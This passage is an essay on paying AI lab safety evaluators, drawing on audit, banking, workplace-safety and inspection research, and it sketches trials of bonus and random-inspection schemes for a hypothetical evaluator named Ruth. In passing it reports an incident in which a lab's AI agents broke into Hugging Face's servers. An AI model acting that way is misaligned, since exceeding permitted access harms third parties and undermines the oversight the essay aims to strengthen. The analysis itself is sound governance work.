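Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that figure by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that false reports fell simply because the trial attracted more honest auditors.

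Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them.

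The trial tested the rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The economists think a higher fee alone would have done little, because auditors could have kept the extra money and reported as before. They also warn that back-checkers and auditors might learn to collude over a longer period.

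This is strong evidence that the same professionals report differently when the company they inspect no longer chooses and pays them. It applies most directly to outside evaluators of AI models. Several labs could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators at random for a fixed fee. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. If an evaluator falsified ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the second team repeated at least one of those tests.

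Accuracy pay would be harder to copy because a second AI tester might miss the same things as the first, whereas a second engineer can simply measure the same chimney. If the second team had used Ruth's original grader, it would also have counted the seven transcripts as refusals, and Ruth would have lost a bonus for agreement because she was right. The checkers would need different methods and some way to settle disagreements. A lab would also lose time if it had to get used to a new evaluator every few months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when checkers need time to learn about the client.

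### How banks pay their risk staff

Banks have a closer equivalent to Ruth in their risk and compliance officers, who can stop a profitable trade or loan. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many of them received bonuses that depended on the profits of the business they were meant to restrain. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, said that banks should pay these staff independently of the areas they oversee.

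European Union law similarly requires banks to judge control staff by the objectives of their own function, whatever the traders earn. The European Banking Authority also advises that most of control staff's pay be fixed. By law, banks must defer part of the bonuses of senior staff and others whose decisions affect the bank's risk. They must usually hold back at least 40% of a bonus for at least four years, or at least 60% if the bonus is very large. Banks must also be able to cancel deferred pay and take back money already paid (clawback).

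These rules allow risk officers to own shares. European banks generally have to pay at least half of a large bonus in shares or similar instruments, even to a head of risk. Scholl's proposal therefore goes further than bank regulation, which stops a risk officer's pay from depending on the profits of a particular desk but lets it depend on how the whole bank does. At an AI lab with one main product, that distinction would do little to protect Ruth.

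The rules are detailed, but there is limited evidence about whether they work. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found that large American banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis, measured partly by the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, were less exposed to extreme losses and had fewer bad loans. This can't show that better pay caused the difference, because a cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans.

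Deferring pay can weaken the incentive to judge risk carefully. In an experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015), Indian loan officers judged real loan applications under different pay schemes. They screened applications more carefully when their pay rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones, but the effect was weaker when the money came three months later. In a theoretical model by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022), banks respond to deferral rules by adjusting the rest of the contract, and very strict rules backfire by leading managers to take less care over risk. British regulators loosened their deferral rules in October 2025, roughly halving the longest period for senior bankers to four years.

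Clawback can also replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) studied companies that chose to adopt clawback for pay based on misstated accounts. Managers manipulated the accounts less, but they cut more real spending, such as research, to reach their profit targets. The two methods together inflated profits as much as before.

Deferring pay helps only if the truth about someone's work comes out during the wait. That is plausible for a concealed test result, which a colleague could find within months, but not for a misjudged chance of catastrophe. A lab could hold back a small part of an evaluator's cash pay for two years and cancel it only if an independent committee found that they had hidden or altered evidence. It should not cancel the money for honest mistakes, or evaluators would have a reason never to reopen their old tests. If managers made the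 decision, they could threaten to cancel the money to discourage unwelcome findings.

### Bonuses for having few incidents

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates and 14% rewarded safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard.

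A worker whose bonus depends on having no injuries can keep it by staying safe or by hiding an injury. Several experts told GAO that workers are most tempted to hide an injury when it is minor and the reward is large. Team bonuses add pressure from colleagues. If one member of a ten-person team reported a cut hand and everyone lost a $500 bonus as a result, the injured worker would have to face nine colleagues who had lost money.

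This argument rests on little research. GAO found only two studies that tested whether safety rewards affected reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of them covered rewards for low injury rates. It asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplace reported injuries, so it measured the nurses' impressions, and its result might not apply elsewhere. Unreported injuries are also hard to count because researchers usually can't see workers' medical records.

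Better evidence that workers hide injuries comes from a related policy, drug testing after accidents. In a study of a large retail chain, these tests appeared to discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to conceal. By contrast, three of the four studies that GAO found on workplace culture and reporting linked a good safety culture to more reports. I think incident bonuses probably suppress reporting, but nobody has measured well by how much.

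An injury bonus can also fail when every report is honest. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, including nine employees of its owner, Transocean. The next year, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance", based on its rate of recorded incidents and a measure of their potential severity. Safety made up a quarter of the executives' bonus formula, and they received about two-thirds of the maximum safety payout. After public criticism, the executives gave that money to a fund for the victims' families.

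The usual incident rate is

rate = recorded incidents × 200,000 / hours worked

At a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year, each incident adds 0.005 to the rate, whether it is a cut that needs stitches or a death. Nine deaths would add 0.045, which the company could offset by having nine fewer minor injuries. Transocean's severity measure should have corrected for this but evidently didn't correct enough. Its board had handled the previous year better. After four deaths in 2009, it withheld the executives' bonuses altogether, which it may not have been able to do if it had been bound by a formula.

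A lab that paid Ruth's team a bonus for a quarter without incidents would invite both problems. The team could classify the seven transcripts as software faults, or it could report everything honestly and collect the bonus in the quarter of its worst failure. Rewarding useful reports is safer. Reviewers could credit a report of a hazard or near miss if it led to a repair, a better test or a changed decision, and ignore the number of reports. Blameless reviews, which software companies already use, would also help.

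### Leaving a lab or losing a job there

Pay can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

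Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said that he had not known about the terms and was embarrassed by them. OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise. The episode shows why a designer should read the exit terms as well as the pay offer. Vested shares in a private company may also be worth much less than they seem, because staff can sell them only when the company allows it.

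In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI and the researchers give very different reasons for the firings.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not describe the breaches in detail.

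The researchers deny that they stepped outside their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his work. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

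According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Wang said that an error by OpenAI's IT staff had given her access to an executive's email, that she opened it by accident, and that she reported it within minutes. The article is an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, and they side firmly with the researchers.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. A lab has good reasons to protect secrets, including details that would help attackers, and an employee can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But the researchers also say the way OpenAI spoke about the dismissals has discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right, because the people who remain don't know exactly what would get them fired.

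Cash pay would not have prevented this. A lab could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what evaluators may share with outside assessors, and by naming someone other than their manager who can quickly approve unclear cases. If it suspects a breach, people with no stake in the release should investigate, and vesting should continue until they finish. Otherwise a manager could threaten Ruth's $1 million in unvested shares just by opening an inquiry.

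### What current rules say about pay

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to a rule on incentives for evaluators. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter, which was published in July 2025 and covers the most capable AI models. Companies that sign it commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture" and must take appropriate measures so that people responsible for managing severe risks take a balanced approach to them.

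The code then lists seven examples of signs that a company has such a culture. One is that the company sets incentives and gives the staff who assess and reduce these risks enough independence "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment" of the risks. The text doesn't mention cash, equity, bonuses or deferral. Because this is only an example, a company could probably argue that it met the commitment in other ways. Signing the code is also voluntary, although the EU's law on AI binds companies whether or not they sign.

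Another example the code lists is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about severe risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information. The code counts dismissal, demotion and negative evaluations as retaliation, so it would cover a bad rating that cost someone a bonus. But it refers to information for "competent authorities", which do not include private evaluators such as METR.

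Samwald and colleagues write that one way for a company to meet the code is to have a senior executive who monitors risk and is not also responsible for research or product development. Under the code, an "independent external" assessor must also have no financial dependence on the company, but there is no such condition for the company's own evaluators, who may hold millions of dollars in company shares.

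American rules place few limits on how labs pay their staff. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees who assess the most serious risks from retaliation when they report a danger through certain channels, but it doesn't regulate their pay. Stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on financial results later found to be wrong. That requirement doesn't cover safety failures or shares that vest simply because an executive stays.

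The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't appear to set rules for staff pay either. Koch says that one of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Gujarat's plants also had outside auditors, but their reports were of little use until someone other than the plants chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work.

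## Testing a pay scheme and spotting displaced effort

Engineers exposed the false audits in Gujarat by measuring the same chimneys again. A lab that pays bonuses for safety work also needs a second measurement, which should cover the work the bonus doesn't reward. The lab has to start measuring before it pays the first bonus, because it can't find out afterwards how carefully people used to read their logs.

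### Before the first payment

The lab first needs to know how its staff spend their time. For two months, each person could record their hours on one randomly chosen day a week under headings such as running tests, improving safeguards, following up odd results and reviewing colleagues' work. A diary that people fill in the same evening is probably more reliable than a survey months later. Self-reports may be inaccurate, as when Kenyan teachers said they set extra homework that their pupils did not report.

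Next, someone outside the safety teams draws four pieces of each person's unmeasured work at random, removes the names, and asks experienced reviewers to score each piece from 0 to 10. The reviewers should not know who will be in the scheme. *Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) tested extra inspections at a Chinese electric-car factory. Team managers gave the inspected workers higher marks, but they also filled in a weekly form counting the inspections at each work station, so they could tell whose work had received more attention.

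All this recording takes time, and a lab can free up some by dropping records that nobody needs. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, asked staff at a German bakery chain how much time each checklist took and how valuable it was. Regional managers predicted which stores would benefit from having fewer checklists. The firm then dropped two slow, unpopular checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales rose, fewer store managers left, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. Team leaders at a lab could write down similar predictions, which would make it harder for them to claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

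A lab should keep some measures secret and not tie pay to them, such as a second jailbreak test that another team holds. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an employee who knows better than her employer which of two tasks is easier. If she can't tell which task will earn more, she has less reason to put all her effort into the easy one, but her income becomes riskier. A secret test that doesn't affect pay avoids that added risk. The lab should tell staff that such tests exist and keep only the contents secret.

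The first bonus should be small, although the lab will learn little from it about displaced effort. In the model of Ruth's week, the unmeasured effort she gives up is proportional to the bonus, so a bonus of $2,000 per percentage point displaces a fifth as much effort as one of $10,000. Detecting an effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. The first round is useful for finding loopholes, faulty graders and quarrels over credit. The lab can then test for displacement in a second round that pays the full rate, still in only some teams.

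Assigning the scheme to whole teams by lottery avoids giving teammates different deals, and the teams that wait provide a comparison. Even so, a scheme that works in a few teams may fail when everyone joins. In *Voluntary audits*, a randomised experiment with school principals in the Argentine province of Chaco, inviting principals to volunteer for an audit improved motivation and performance when few were invited, but had the opposite effect when many were.

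Finally, the lab writes down the result that would end the scheme, such as a one-point fall in review scores relative to the waiting teams. Otherwise, managers who have announced a bonus will be tempted to extend it for another quarter. The lab should keep measuring after it stops paying, since British doctors' scores fell when their payments ended.

### What displaced effort looks like

| Sign | How it looks in the data | Another possible cause |
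|---|---|---|
| Paid and unpaid measures move apart | The paid jailbreak rate falls but the secret one doesn't, or review scores drop only in scheme teams | A new model that affects the two tests differently |
| Results bunch just past a threshold | Far more results are slightly better than the cutoff than slightly worse | Rounding |
| People choose easier cases | Average difficulty falls, using ratings from before anyone chose a case | An unusually easy batch |
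| Staff report fewer problems | Reports fall, but independent searchers find as many problems as before | A confusing new reporting form |
| People leave unmeasured work | Transfers and resignations rise mainly in exploratory roles | A rival lab hiring for those roles |

A gain that vanishes on the next test is also suspicious, as it was when Chicago teachers altered their pupils' answers.

Bunching is fairly easy to check. If 60 results lie very close to the cutoff, about 30 should fall on each side. The probability that 42 or more would fall by chance on the side that earns the bonus is less than 0.2%.

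Reports are harder to interpret, because staff may be reporting less or may have less to report. Suppose they report 60 problems in half a year. An independent team finds 40, and 30 of those are also on the staff's list. If the two searches are independent, then

estimated total = reported × found independently / found by both

which gives 60 × 40 / 30, or 80 problems. In the next half-year staff report only 36. The independent team again finds 40, of which staff had reported 18, so the estimated total is 36 × 40 / 18, which is still 80. The models are no safer, but staff now report 45% of the problems instead of 75%. If both groups tend to notice the same obvious problems, the true total is higher than this method suggests.

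### How small a change a lab can detect

Suppose review scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The lab wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of d points (this chance is called power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With one score per person, it needs

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Detecting a half-point fall takes about 250 people in the scheme and another 250 outside it. A one-point fall takes about 63 in each group. A lab with 100 safety staff, split evenly, can reliably detect only a fall of about 1.1 points or more.

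Scoring the same people repeatedly helps a lot. If reviewers score n pieces of each person's work before the scheme and n after it, and the lab compares the changes, it can multiply the number of people it needs by

2 × (1 − ρ) / n

where ρ is the correlation between two scores for the same person. With four pieces each time and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.25, so a half-point fall takes about 63 people per group instead of 250. For 100 staff, reviewers would have to read 800 pieces.

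The call-centre experiment in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* also got many observations from a small workforce, with more than 6,500 calls from just over 80 workers. Paying workers for outperforming one another raised productivity but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage.

More scores can't fully make up for having few teams, because teammates share a manager and some of the same luck. If 5% of the variation in how people's scores change comes from their team, a lab with teams of ten needs 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, times as many people, which raises the number per group from 63 to about 91. Two labs with 100 safety staff each could reach that number by running the same trial and pooling the results. They could share average changes in scores without sharing confidential work, though they should take legal advice before exchanging anything about pay.

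A lab on its own can also use the diaries and interviews. It can ask staff, including anyone who transfers or resigns, which tasks they have dropped or postponed since the bonus began. If most name transcript reading, and the diaries show fewer hours on it, the lab has good reason to act even if the scores are inconclusive.

### Inspecting work at random

If no metric is good enough to base pay on, a lab can inspect some of the work at random and pay according to what it finds. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) was written with regulators and technology companies in mind, but its model also fits an employee who does a job and decides whether to take a safety step that takes extra effort. An inspection shows only whether she took that step. She loses her payment if she fails an inspection, or if skipping the step causes visible harm.

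Let T be the payment, c the cost of the step to her, α the chance that skipping it causes visible harm, and β the chance of an inspection. If the rest of her work stays the same, she takes the step when

T − c ≥ (1 − α) × (1 − β) × T

The right-hand side is the payment multiplied by Ruth's chance of getting away with skipping the step. Suppose she would need $500 to make up for the effort of following up odd results, and skipping it causes visible harm 1% of the time.

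| Payment at stake | Lowest chance of inspection that works |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 49.5% |
| $2,000 | 24.2% |
| $5,000 | 9.1% |
| $10,000 | 4.0% |
| $50,000 | 0% |

A lab can inspect work less often when employees stand to lose a larger payment. *Analyzing Wage Theft in Day Labor Markets via Principal Agent Models* (2024) describes a similar trade-off for employers who underpay casual workers. In its simulations, employers withheld about as much pay when inspection was certain and the penalty was halved as when inspection was half as likely and the full penalty applied.

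Without inspections, the lab would have to put $50,000 at stake. If visible harm followed only once in 10,000 times, the amount would rise to $5 million. Fallah and Jordan prove that when harm is rare enough, even an employer who hands over the full value of the work can't make the step worthwhile without inspections. This is another reason not to rely on accident-free bonuses to prevent rare disasters.

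Very large stakes are risky when inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors wrongly fail 2% of careful work, about one careful person in 1,250 loses the full $10,000 under the larger stake, while about one in 100 loses $1,000 under the smaller one. A moderate stake with more inspections seems better, since the lab also gets more samples of its unmeasured work.

The inspector should check whether Ruth opened the odd transcripts, repeated the runs and recorded what she ruled out, but should not fail her for an honest mistake in interpreting the transcripts. Opening a transcript doesn't prove she read it properly, so the lab might also plant a few known failures for her to find.

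Some work costs much more to inspect than other work. Fallah and Jordan show that as inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses fewer of them and pays more. If there are enough people who differ only in how expensive they are to inspect, an employer with a fixed number of inspectors does not inspect the more expensive half at all. People could then escape inspection by making their work harder to check. At a lab, exploratory research would probably be the first to go unchecked. Choosing whom to inspect by lot, and allowing as many hours as each inspection needs, would prevent this.

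### What inspections have done in practice

Random inspections seem to have made ordinary workplaces safer. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The lower costs make it less likely that firms had simply stopped recording minor injuries.

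Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, also found a 9% reduction in serious injuries, over the five years after an inspection. They calculated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. A lab could target some of its inspections too, but it needs the random ones to learn how common careless work is.

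People may be more careful only while an inspector is present. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that 5.93% of patients admitted to major teaching hospitals during inspection weeks died, compared with 6.41% in other weeks. Across all 1,984 hospitals, the difference was smaller (7.03% against 7.21%), according to Healthcare Dive. A lab can avoid this kind of temporary improvement by inspecting work that is already finished.

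Inspection can work well with pay for output. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (2013) describes a field experiment at a data-entry firm. Workers produced more after moving from hourly pay to piece rates, and enough monitoring could improve the quality of their work.

But people may dislike being inspected. At the car factory, inspectors made one extra visit a week for six weeks to randomly chosen work stations and rated each worker on the spot. The 116 workers at those stations got better marks than the 200 at the others, but were also more likely to quit. Cai, Luo and Wang calculate that replacing those who left made the extra inspections cost more than they were worth.

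Inspection can also displace effort. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, paid 91 students €20 each to identify four boxes of euro coins at home and bring them back at an agreed time. For two of the three groups, they checked one of the four boxes and fined students who made too many mistakes. A €1 fine did not improve accuracy. With a €15 fine and a stricter limit on mistakes, the average number of mistakes fell from 10.2 to 6.9. Belot and Schröder treat this as a real improvement, but students varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

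Under either fine, students were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late, which carried no penalty. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating for being distrusted. Checked students also had to come back another day for the rest of their money, which may have annoyed them. A lab should explain why it inspects and make inspections as convenient as possible.

Evidence on inspecting research comes mostly from theory. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated 100 competing labs. The labs with the most papers were the most likely to produce successors. Without audits, careless work took over in nearly every run. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of runs, mainly because labs linked to an audited one began to take more care. The researchers built that response into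 the simulation, so only a real trial, which they recommend, could show whether it happens.

### One scheme over two review cycles

Suppose Ruth's lab has 100 safety staff in ten equal teams, and each team maintains a safeguard. After two months of diaries and blind reviews, the lab picks five teams at random to receive a bonus. Each member of those teams gets $2,000 for every percentage point by which their safeguard improves on its previous version when tested on fresh prompts. If the first half-year goes well, the rate rises to $10,000.

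The lab agrees in advance to end the bonus if review scores fall by one point relative to the other teams, or by half a point if at least two other warning signs also appear.

| Measure (before → first cycle → second cycle) | Scheme teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, paid test | 3.0% → 2.4% → 1.0% | 3.0% → 2.7% → 2.4% |
| Attack success, secret test | 3.1% → 2.6% → 2.3% | 3.1% → 2.8% → 2.5% |
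| Review score for unmeasured work | 6.2 → 6.1 → 5.4 | 6.1 → 6.2 → 6.2 |
| Weekly hours on unmeasured work | 21 → 20 → 15 | 21 → 21 → 20 |
| Share of independently found problems that staff had reported | 75% → 72% → 45% | 74% → 75% → 73% |

In the first cycle, review scores fall by 0.1 for teams in the scheme and rise by 0.1 for the others, a difference of 0.2 points. The margin of error is about half a point either way, so the lab can't tell whether the bonus has displaced any effort. In the interviews, the lab learns that two teams disagree about who should get credit for a shared filter. It settles the dispute and raises the rate as planned.

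By the end of the second cycle, scores on the paid test look excellent, and members of the scheme teams earn an average of $14,000 each in that half-year. But their scores on the secret test have improved hardly more than the other teams' scores, which suggests that people have tuned their safeguards to the kind of prompts the paid test uses. Their review scores are now 0.9 points lower relative to the other teams, well beyond the margin of error. They also spend less time on unmeasured work and report fewer of the problems that independent searchers find.

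The head of one scheme team argues for continuing the bonus for another half-year, because 0.9 is less than one point. The second condition applies anyway, so the lab ends the bonus. It keeps the jailbreak rate on the dashboard and again draws five teams, this time for a different arrangement. Each member of those teams will receive $5,000 every half-year unless a random inspection shows that they failed to follow up on odd results. The lab will inspect one person in ten, slightly more than the 9.1% calculated earlier. It will continue the diaries, secret tests and blind reviews in all ten teams, and ask anyone who resigns whether the inspections were a reason.
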